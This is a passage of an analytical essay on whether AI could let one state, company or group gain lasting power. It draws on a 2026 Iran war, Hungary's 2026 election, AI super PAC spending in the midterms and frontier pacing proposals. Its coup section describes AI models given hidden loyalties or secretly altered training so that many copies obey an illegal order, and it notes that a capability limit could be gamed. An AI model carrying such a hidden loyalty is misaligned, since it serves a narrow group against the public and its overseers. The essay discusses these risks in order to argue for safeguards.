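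One reason the United States did not gain more is that it had very few bombs: nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon assessed the plan for a nuclear attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and kill up to 2.7 million people, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could still have advanced into western Europe.

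The United States was also reluctant to attack a recent ally just after a world war, and it overestimated how much time it had. In July 1949 American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its first one the following month.

Someone who expects AI to bring dominance can fairly reply that an AI leader might have millions of useful weapons instead of a few dozen bombs. But the Soviet Union of the 1940s had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Russia and China would be harder to dominate today because they do, and the leaders of a state that tried might be just as reluctant to kill millions of people.

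### The war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a more recent test of what AI adds to a large military advantage. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November 2026, reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), the opening strikes killed many senior officials and commanders, including the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei.

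But they did not end the war. The two sides signed a memorandum in June to end it, but by the end of that month The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) reported that America's Gulf allies had lost faith in its security guarantee while Iran asserted control over the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil. On 11 July, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (Holland and Alashray, 2026) reported renewed fighting and rising oil prices. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported that by August two major diplomatic efforts had each produced only a pause. That month Iran rejected a new ceasefire and kept the strait shut, according to Hilotin's *Iran rejects new ceasefire, demands permanent end to conflict*.

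In early December the talks were still stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start. The United States said it was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran still claimed control of the strait. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported that tankers were hitting the mines despite American military protection. If Iran's claims are right, Iran was offsetting America's advantage without copying it, because sea mines are an old, cheap technology that a country can use without good AI.

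Fast targeting also depends on accurate information. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

The AI may still have helped the United States. Nobody knows how many targets the same forces would have hit without Maven, or whether the war would have gone worse. But the speed of choosing targets evidently wasn't what prevented a settlement. The United States could destroy a great deal in a day but still couldn't make Iran's remaining leaders accept its terms or stop threatening ships.

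Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, makes a similar point about Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much stronger than its opponents but did not get the political result it wanted. In Aschenbrenner's example, the 1991 war against Iraq, the coalition wanted to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and better weapons were enough. After the 2003 invasion, the United States wanted to change how Iraq was governed, which was much harder. A military advantage can therefore be decisive for one aim and insufficient for another.

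### What could make AI different

AI might give a country more power than the atomic bomb or Maven did if it advanced faster, improved many abilities at once and could defeat retaliation.

The American nuclear monopoly ended before the United States had enough bombs to make full use of it. To avoid the same problem, an AI leader would need to turn new designs into working forces faster than rivals could close the gap. It could copy a new program onto all its computers within hours, but it couldn't add factories, aircraft or trained crews that quickly. Cyberattacks come closest to being fast enough, because they need few new physical weapons.

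A lead across many fields would be harder to offset than a lead in one. The atomic bomb couldn't supply a city, and faster targeting didn't clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz. In both cases, the weaker side could apply pressure that the new technology did little to prevent. A country far ahead in mine clearance, missile defence, intelligence, manufacturing and diplomacy at once would leave its rivals fewer ways to apply such pressure. Current AI is general enough to make such a broad lead conceivable, but it is much better at some kinds of work than others, and the armed forces would have to adopt it in each of those fields.

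Against a nuclear-armed rival, the ability to stop retaliation matters most. A country that was ten years ahead in everything else could still lose several cities if it attacked. Scores on general AI tests are weak evidence of this ability. Better evidence would include a demonstrated ability to track all of the rival's submarines for months, or to break into a command system disconnected from outside networks. The leading country would have good reason to keep either ability secret, because a rival that learned of it could move its weapons, change its procedures or strike first.

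## Whether a winner can make its advantage permanent

A winner can entrench itself by using its position to stop rivals from contesting it later, which could turn even a narrow or lucky victory into a durable advantage. Term limits are one obstacle. Barack Obama's campaign had better tools than Mitt Romney's in 2012, but no tools could have won Obama a third term, because the US Constitution limits presidents to two. A winner that could remove such limits could stop its rivals from competing, so it would no longer need better tools than theirs.

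### Why an election victory expires

Democracies have several ways of making victories temporary. A fixed term forces the winner to face the voters again by a known date. The secret ballot stops the government from punishing people who vote against it, or from checking whether people it bribed voted as agreed. Independent counting stops the government from announcing a false result, and the losing party stays free to compete in the next election.

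All of these depend on people doing their jobs when the government would rather they didn't. Election officials have to report an unwelcome count, judges have to uphold it, and police officers and soldiers have to obey whoever won. A government can replace these people with loyalists. It can also leave the voting and counting alone and make it harder for the opposition to compete, for example by redrawing constituencies, taking over broadcasters or spending public money on its own campaign.

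### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally KDNP won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution, and kept a majority that large for most of the next 16 years. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe, describes how Fidesz used this power to rewrite the electoral system and choose senior officials in the constitutional court, the prosecution service, the state audit office and the media regulator. Fidesz also put many of its policies into laws that only another two-thirds majority could change. Such rules normally force parties to compromise, but here they protected Fidesz's policies from later governments.

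Hungary's new electoral system filled 106 of the 199 seats from constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 93 from national party lists. A compensation rule further helped the largest party. In 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with about 45 per cent of the list vote. In 2024 parliament redrew more than a third of the constituencies without using an independent body, according to the International Election Observation Mission's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026).

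Fidesz also had far more money and airtime than its opponents. Parliament removed the limits on campaign spending in 2025. A 2018 change had already exempted government announcements from campaign rules, so the state could pay for mailings and billboards that repeated the party's messages. On the public television channel M1, the government got about 43 per cent of news airtime and Fidesz another 22 per cent, and this coverage was mostly neutral or positive. The main opposition party, TISZA, got about 29 per cent, mostly negative.

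TISZA, led by Péter Magyar, still won the election of 12 April 2026 by a landslide.

| Party | List votes | Constituencies won | Total seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| TISZA | 53.2% | 96 | 141 (71%) |
| Fidesz–KDNP | 38.6% | 10 | 52 (26%) |
| Mi Hazánk | 5.6% | 0 | 6 (3%) |

The electoral system Fidesz had designed made the party's defeat much larger. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) calls the system "heavily distorting". TISZA got about 1.4 times as many list votes as Fidesz but won almost ten times as many constituencies. In the ratio form of the contest success function, that corresponds to an r of about 7. With r that high, a party with a modest lead in votes wins most of the constituencies, and until 2026 that party had always been Fidesz.

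DW lists the distorted electoral laws among the reasons for Orbán's defeat. The others include a widespread wish for change, Magyar's talent as a leader, and the withdrawal of almost all the other opposition parties, which kept Orbán's opponents from splitting their votes.

TISZA's 14.6-point lead in the 2026 election shows that an entrenched party can lose when it is unpopular enough. Hispán reports that economic stagnation, very high inflation and a scandal over a pardon had all damaged the government. Fidesz's advantages could still have been decisive in a closer election. Nobody has measured how many votes the media bias and public money were worth, but if they improved Fidesz's margin by 5 points, TISZA would have led by almost 20 on equal terms. If that lead had been only 4 points, the same advantage would have put Fidesz narrowly ahead.

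Fidesz had also done much less to weaken voting and counting than to weaken its competitors. The election took place on time. Fidesz appointees dominated the national election commission, and observers heard credible reports of pressure on Roma voters. But the observers assessed voting positively in 99 per cent of the polling stations they visited and found nearly all the counts transparent. Orbán conceded on election night. Hungary is therefore a good test of how far a government can tilt an election and still lose it, but it provides little evidence about a government that falsifies the count or refuses to leave.

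Some of the old government's power could have outlasted its defeat. The previous parliament chose seven members of the election commission, whose terms run until September 2031. TISZA can change such arrangements because it has 141 seats and a two-thirds majority requires 133. With nine fewer seats, Magyar would still have become prime minister, but he would have needed votes from other parties to rewrite the laws Fidesz had protected.

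In June 2026 the new parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, and the government introduced bills to reform public broadcasting and abolish an office that had harassed journalists and opposition groups. Hispán welcomes these steps but warns TISZA against entrenching itself, since the party now has the same power to rewrite the constitution that Fidesz had.

### Replacing the people a ruler needs

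If Orbán had refused to leave office, he would have needed police, soldiers and officials to support him. People in those jobs sometimes refuse. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to take over the Soviet government failed within three days, partly because soldiers would not attack the Russian parliament building.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems did much of the work of the armed forces and the government, a small group that controlled those systems would need few human helpers. A head of state might insist on AI that obeyed no one else. Someone at an AI company might give its models a hidden loyalty that would remain when other organisations used them. A few people might have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. The group could be inside a government, a company or both.

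The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is to be exposed. Suppose each person it needs has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it.

| People the plot needs | Chance that nobody exposes it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Less than 0.01% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% |

Soldiers don't decide independently. They often wait to see what others do, so one refusal or success can lead to more of the same. But a plot is still generally easier to carry out when it needs fewer people, because ten people can keep a secret much more easily than a thousand.

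Replacing people with AI could make a seizure of power easier or harder. Thousands of copies of one model are likely to respond to an order in much the same way. They might all refuse an illegal order if the developer has trained the model well to do so, which would be a stronger protection than human soldiers offer, but they might all obey if someone has secretly changed its training. The risk therefore depends heavily on who can change the model and whether anyone outside that group would notice.

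### Institutions that no longer depend on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power without anybody seizing it. Governments need their citizens to pay taxes, work and serve in the armed forces, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to serve. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could get its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines. Citizens could still vote, but the government would face fewer consequences for ignoring them.

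This outcome could happen even if nobody wanted it. A company that kept people in jobs AI could do more cheaply would lose business to competitors, and a country that protected those jobs might fall behind others. Changes in one part of society could also speed up changes in another. For example, companies that needed few workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that suited them, while workers who had lost their jobs would have less money and bargaining power to oppose those laws.

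Governments funded largely by oil are a partial comparison. They need less from taxpayers, and many are undemocratic. But Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and has remained one. Good institutions can therefore survive when a government becomes less dependent on taxes. It is harder to say whether they would survive if the government also stopped needing workers and soldiers, because no country has been in that position.

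*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. But if millions of people lost their incomes, companies would lose customers, and unrest or a deep recession could slow AI development long before people had lost all their power. This makes a smooth decline less likely, though a society in crisis could also be easier for a small group to take over.

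### Why small campaign effects say little about these dangers

AI could endanger democracy even if it changes few votes, as most campaign messages do close to a general election. A government that replaced its soldiers with machines would no longer need to persuade soldiers to follow orders, and one that no longer needed taxpayers could ignore their objections. Either change could help a government stay in power without having to out-persuade or outcompete its rivals under agreed rules.

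Experiments on leaflets and Facebook adverts shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of the risk that AI will be able to replace a country's soldiers within ten years, because their results would have been the same either way. They do count against a different route to power, in which a party or company uses AI to persuade a free electorate to give up its rights.

Evidence about how quickly rivals catch up is more relevant. If several organisations have equally capable AI, it is harder for any one group to have sole access to abilities that nobody else can detect or resist.

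### What could stop a seizure of power

The leading American AI companies have been only weeks or months apart. A group that tried to use one company's AI to take power would face opponents with AI nearly as good. But this helps only if the opponents' AI is deployed where it could stop the attempt. If one company's models ran most of a country's military systems, three equally capable competitors might be no help in the first few days. Competition also gives little protection against a head of state who controls the armed forces' AI, whichever company made it. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, competition adds to the problem by pushing companies and governments to replace people with AI.

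Slow adoption protects better against a coup than against a gradual loss of influence. Armed forces usually take years to adopt new technology, and as long as most soldiers are human, a coup needs many of them. The gradual loss could happen even if adoption took decades, though people would have more time to notice it and respond.

Courts and legislatures could use that time to forbid military AI that answers to one person, mandate inspections for hidden loyalties, and require several officials to approve important orders. It is uncertain whether they would act soon enough. Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in that time. Courts also depend on other people to enforce their decisions, and a long-serving government may have chosen the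 judges. In Hungary, the constitutional court reportedly annulled several rulings that had found violations in cases about public broadcasters and equal opportunity for political parties.

Finally, the public could resist by voting against a government, striking, protesting or refusing to carry out orders. Except for voting, these methods work mainly because institutions need people's cooperation, so they would work best before AI had replaced much of that cooperation. The 2026 midterm elections in the United States provide some evidence of how people respond to the AI industry's power while they can still do so by voting.

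### What AI money bought in the 2026 midterms

AI could make a few people extremely rich, and they might use the money to influence the government that is supposed to regulate them. The industry openly tried this in 2026, when its super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

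The industry was divided over regulation. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wanted stronger safeguards and got much of its money from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to Public First Action, as the radio station WYSU (2026) reported.

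#### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, according to figures from The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That candidate, Alex Bores, was a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the state's main AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of pro-safety groups' spending in support of him range from $15 million to $19 million.

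Bores lost, but the result is hard to call a victory for Leading the Future. Fortune (2026) reported that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either side. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a strategic victory, according to an article on the website of the AI policy group Encode. He claimed that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Carson had an obvious reason to find something good in an expensive defeat, but OpenAI had begun to support stronger regulation by then.

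The larger spender lost this race, and the smaller one defeated the man it opposed without getting a winner who agreed with it.

#### Why the win rates mislead

In the summer, the networks' records looked strong. CNBC reported that of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. Every candidate Public First Action had supported had won except Bores.

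A group can get a high success rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the safe races from the close ones. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

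*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sataua gives results for some of the closest races elsewhere.

| Race | AI industry spending | Result for the candidate it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million from pro-industry groups for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost by 4.4 points |
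| Senate, Nebraska | $0.3 million from Public First's network for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won by 6.6 points |
| House, Montana's 1st District | $0.6 million from Leading the Future's network for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Lost by about 6 points |
| House, Florida's 25th District | $0.9 million from Public First's network for Scott Singer (Republican) | Lost by 5.1 points |
| House, Florida's 25th District | $0.3 million from Leading the Future's network for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Won by 5.1 points |

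Three of the four Republicans lost, including one the pro-safety network supported, in a year when their party lost control of both houses of Congress. The party's unpopularity explains this pattern at least as well as AI money does.

The sums were also too small to test what a very rich industry could do. If 1.8 million people voted in South Carolina, Graham lost by about 79,000 votes. At $200 per net vote, the figure Hewitt and colleagues assumed for television, the $4.8 million spent on her would have gained about 24,000 votes. Closing the gap that remained would have cost another $16 million, less than Andreessen and Horowitz each gave to Leading the Future. Spending usually becomes less effective as it increases, so the true cost could have been much higher. But a group with enough money and a close race could reasonably expect to change the result.

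#### The backlash

Spending on a candidate can also hurt that candidate. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs changed their tactics after a backlash from both parties. As of late October, they had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank. Its staff may have thought more spending would do harm.

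Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns paid for adverts about data centres, big technology companies or related subjects. Democratic campaigns used such messages more than four times as often as Republican ones. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, and it published the count before the vote, so the count shows which messages campaigns thought would work but not whether they did. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win. The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which are clearer evidence of public opinion because voters were deciding about data centres and not about a party.

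OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But influence doesn't always require winning elections. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them. If a well-funded attack might cut a legislator's chance of re-election from 50 to 43 per cent, and few constituents care about the bill, the legislator may decide it isn't worth the risk. The threat of losing a few votes could therefore have a large effect on policy, even if the group never runs the adverts.

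A threat like that loses its force if the group keeps losing, or if voters begin to care about the subject. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for defeating Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the candidate Elon Musk supported in Texas also lost, as did two billionaires who ran for office themselves. However, a California ballot measure for a wealth tax was trailing the day after the vote.

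The midterms show that $79 million from a divided industry was not enough to buy political control when voters were already angry about AI. We can infer much less from them about what would happen if the industry were united, had a hundred times as much to spend, or used its money on lobbying, news organisations and jobs for former officials instead of on elections.

### Proposals to slow the leaders down

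In November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits on their own companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models, place evaluators inside the companies that build them, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

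The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version of this wait. If only one company waited 90 days, it would lose a lot of time to its competitors, which is a good reason for a law that applies to every company.

At the end of the month, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

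#### What a wait would do to a lead

A waiting period that applied equally to everyone wouldn't shorten the leader's head start. If the leader gets a stronger model six months before its rival and both have to wait 90 days to use it for research, the leader still has six months of sole use. But the wait would make those six months less valuable.

Suppose AI doubles its own capability every month, and a company has to wait after each doubling before starting the next.

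| Wait after each doubling | Time per doubling | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 64 times the rival's capability |
| 60 days | About 3 months | 4 times |
| 90 days | About 4 months | 2.8 times |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited, and a doubling might not count as "much stronger" under the law. But such a rule would matter most when models improve quickly, which is when a lead is most dangerous, and would hardly affect companies whose models improve slowly.

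Altman and Brockman's limits would narrow the gap more directly. A leader that reached a limit would have to stop until it could show its safeguards were good enough, while followers could keep improving until they reached it too. The companies would then compete on price, chips and customers more than on capability.

This works only if the limit measures the right thing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit based on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Such training could make a model much better at research while hardly changing how well it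 predicts text.

A wait or a limit in one country would not bind companies elsewhere. If Chinese developers ignored an American one, they would gain on the American leaders. This would reduce the risk that one American company becomes dominant, but many people who worry about that risk would like a Chinese lead even less.

#### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Critics on the right and left suspect that the companies want rules that would keep them ahead. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative National Review, said the proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. After Amodei's earlier essay in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf,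 2026) welcomed the idea that AI needs regulation but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), in the left-leaning New Republic, argued that the solution shouldn't be left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The charge is most plausible when applied to compliance costs. Suppose assessments, testing and evaluators cost a company $50 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 10 per cent for one with $500 million. A newcomer close to the frontier might decide not to try to reach it. A law that applied only to the most capable models would spare small companies these costs until they became serious competitors, which is when the leaders would most like them to face an obstacle.

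The charge fits the waiting period less well. A company that expects its lead to reinforce itself has the most to lose from a rule that stops it from using its best model on its own research. A leader that expects rivals to overtake it might want everyone to slow down, but Karpf's complaint was that Amodei's company was ahead. A rule can also be good for the public and profitable for the company that proposes it. The best way to judge a rule is by who would have to obey each provision and what they would lose by obeying it, rather than by its proposer's motives.

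A separate problem is that the proposals deal mostly with how fast AI improves, while Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned with whom it obeys. A company could comply with every waiting period and still build a model with a hidden loyalty, and a head of state could misuse a model well below any limit on capability. Evaluators inside the companies would help if they had the authority and skill to look for such loyalties. It would also help to have a rule that no single person can change what a widely used model will do.

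Letting the government block training also moves power from companies to officials. Those officials could use that power to protect the public, but a president could also use it to favour a loyal company or punish a hostile one. Hungary's election commission and media regulator were supposed to be independent, but Fidesz gained influence over them by appointing their members. A government would find it harder to do the same with an AI regulator if the regulator's members served fixed terms, their appointments needed support from more than one party, and companies could challenge its decisions in court.
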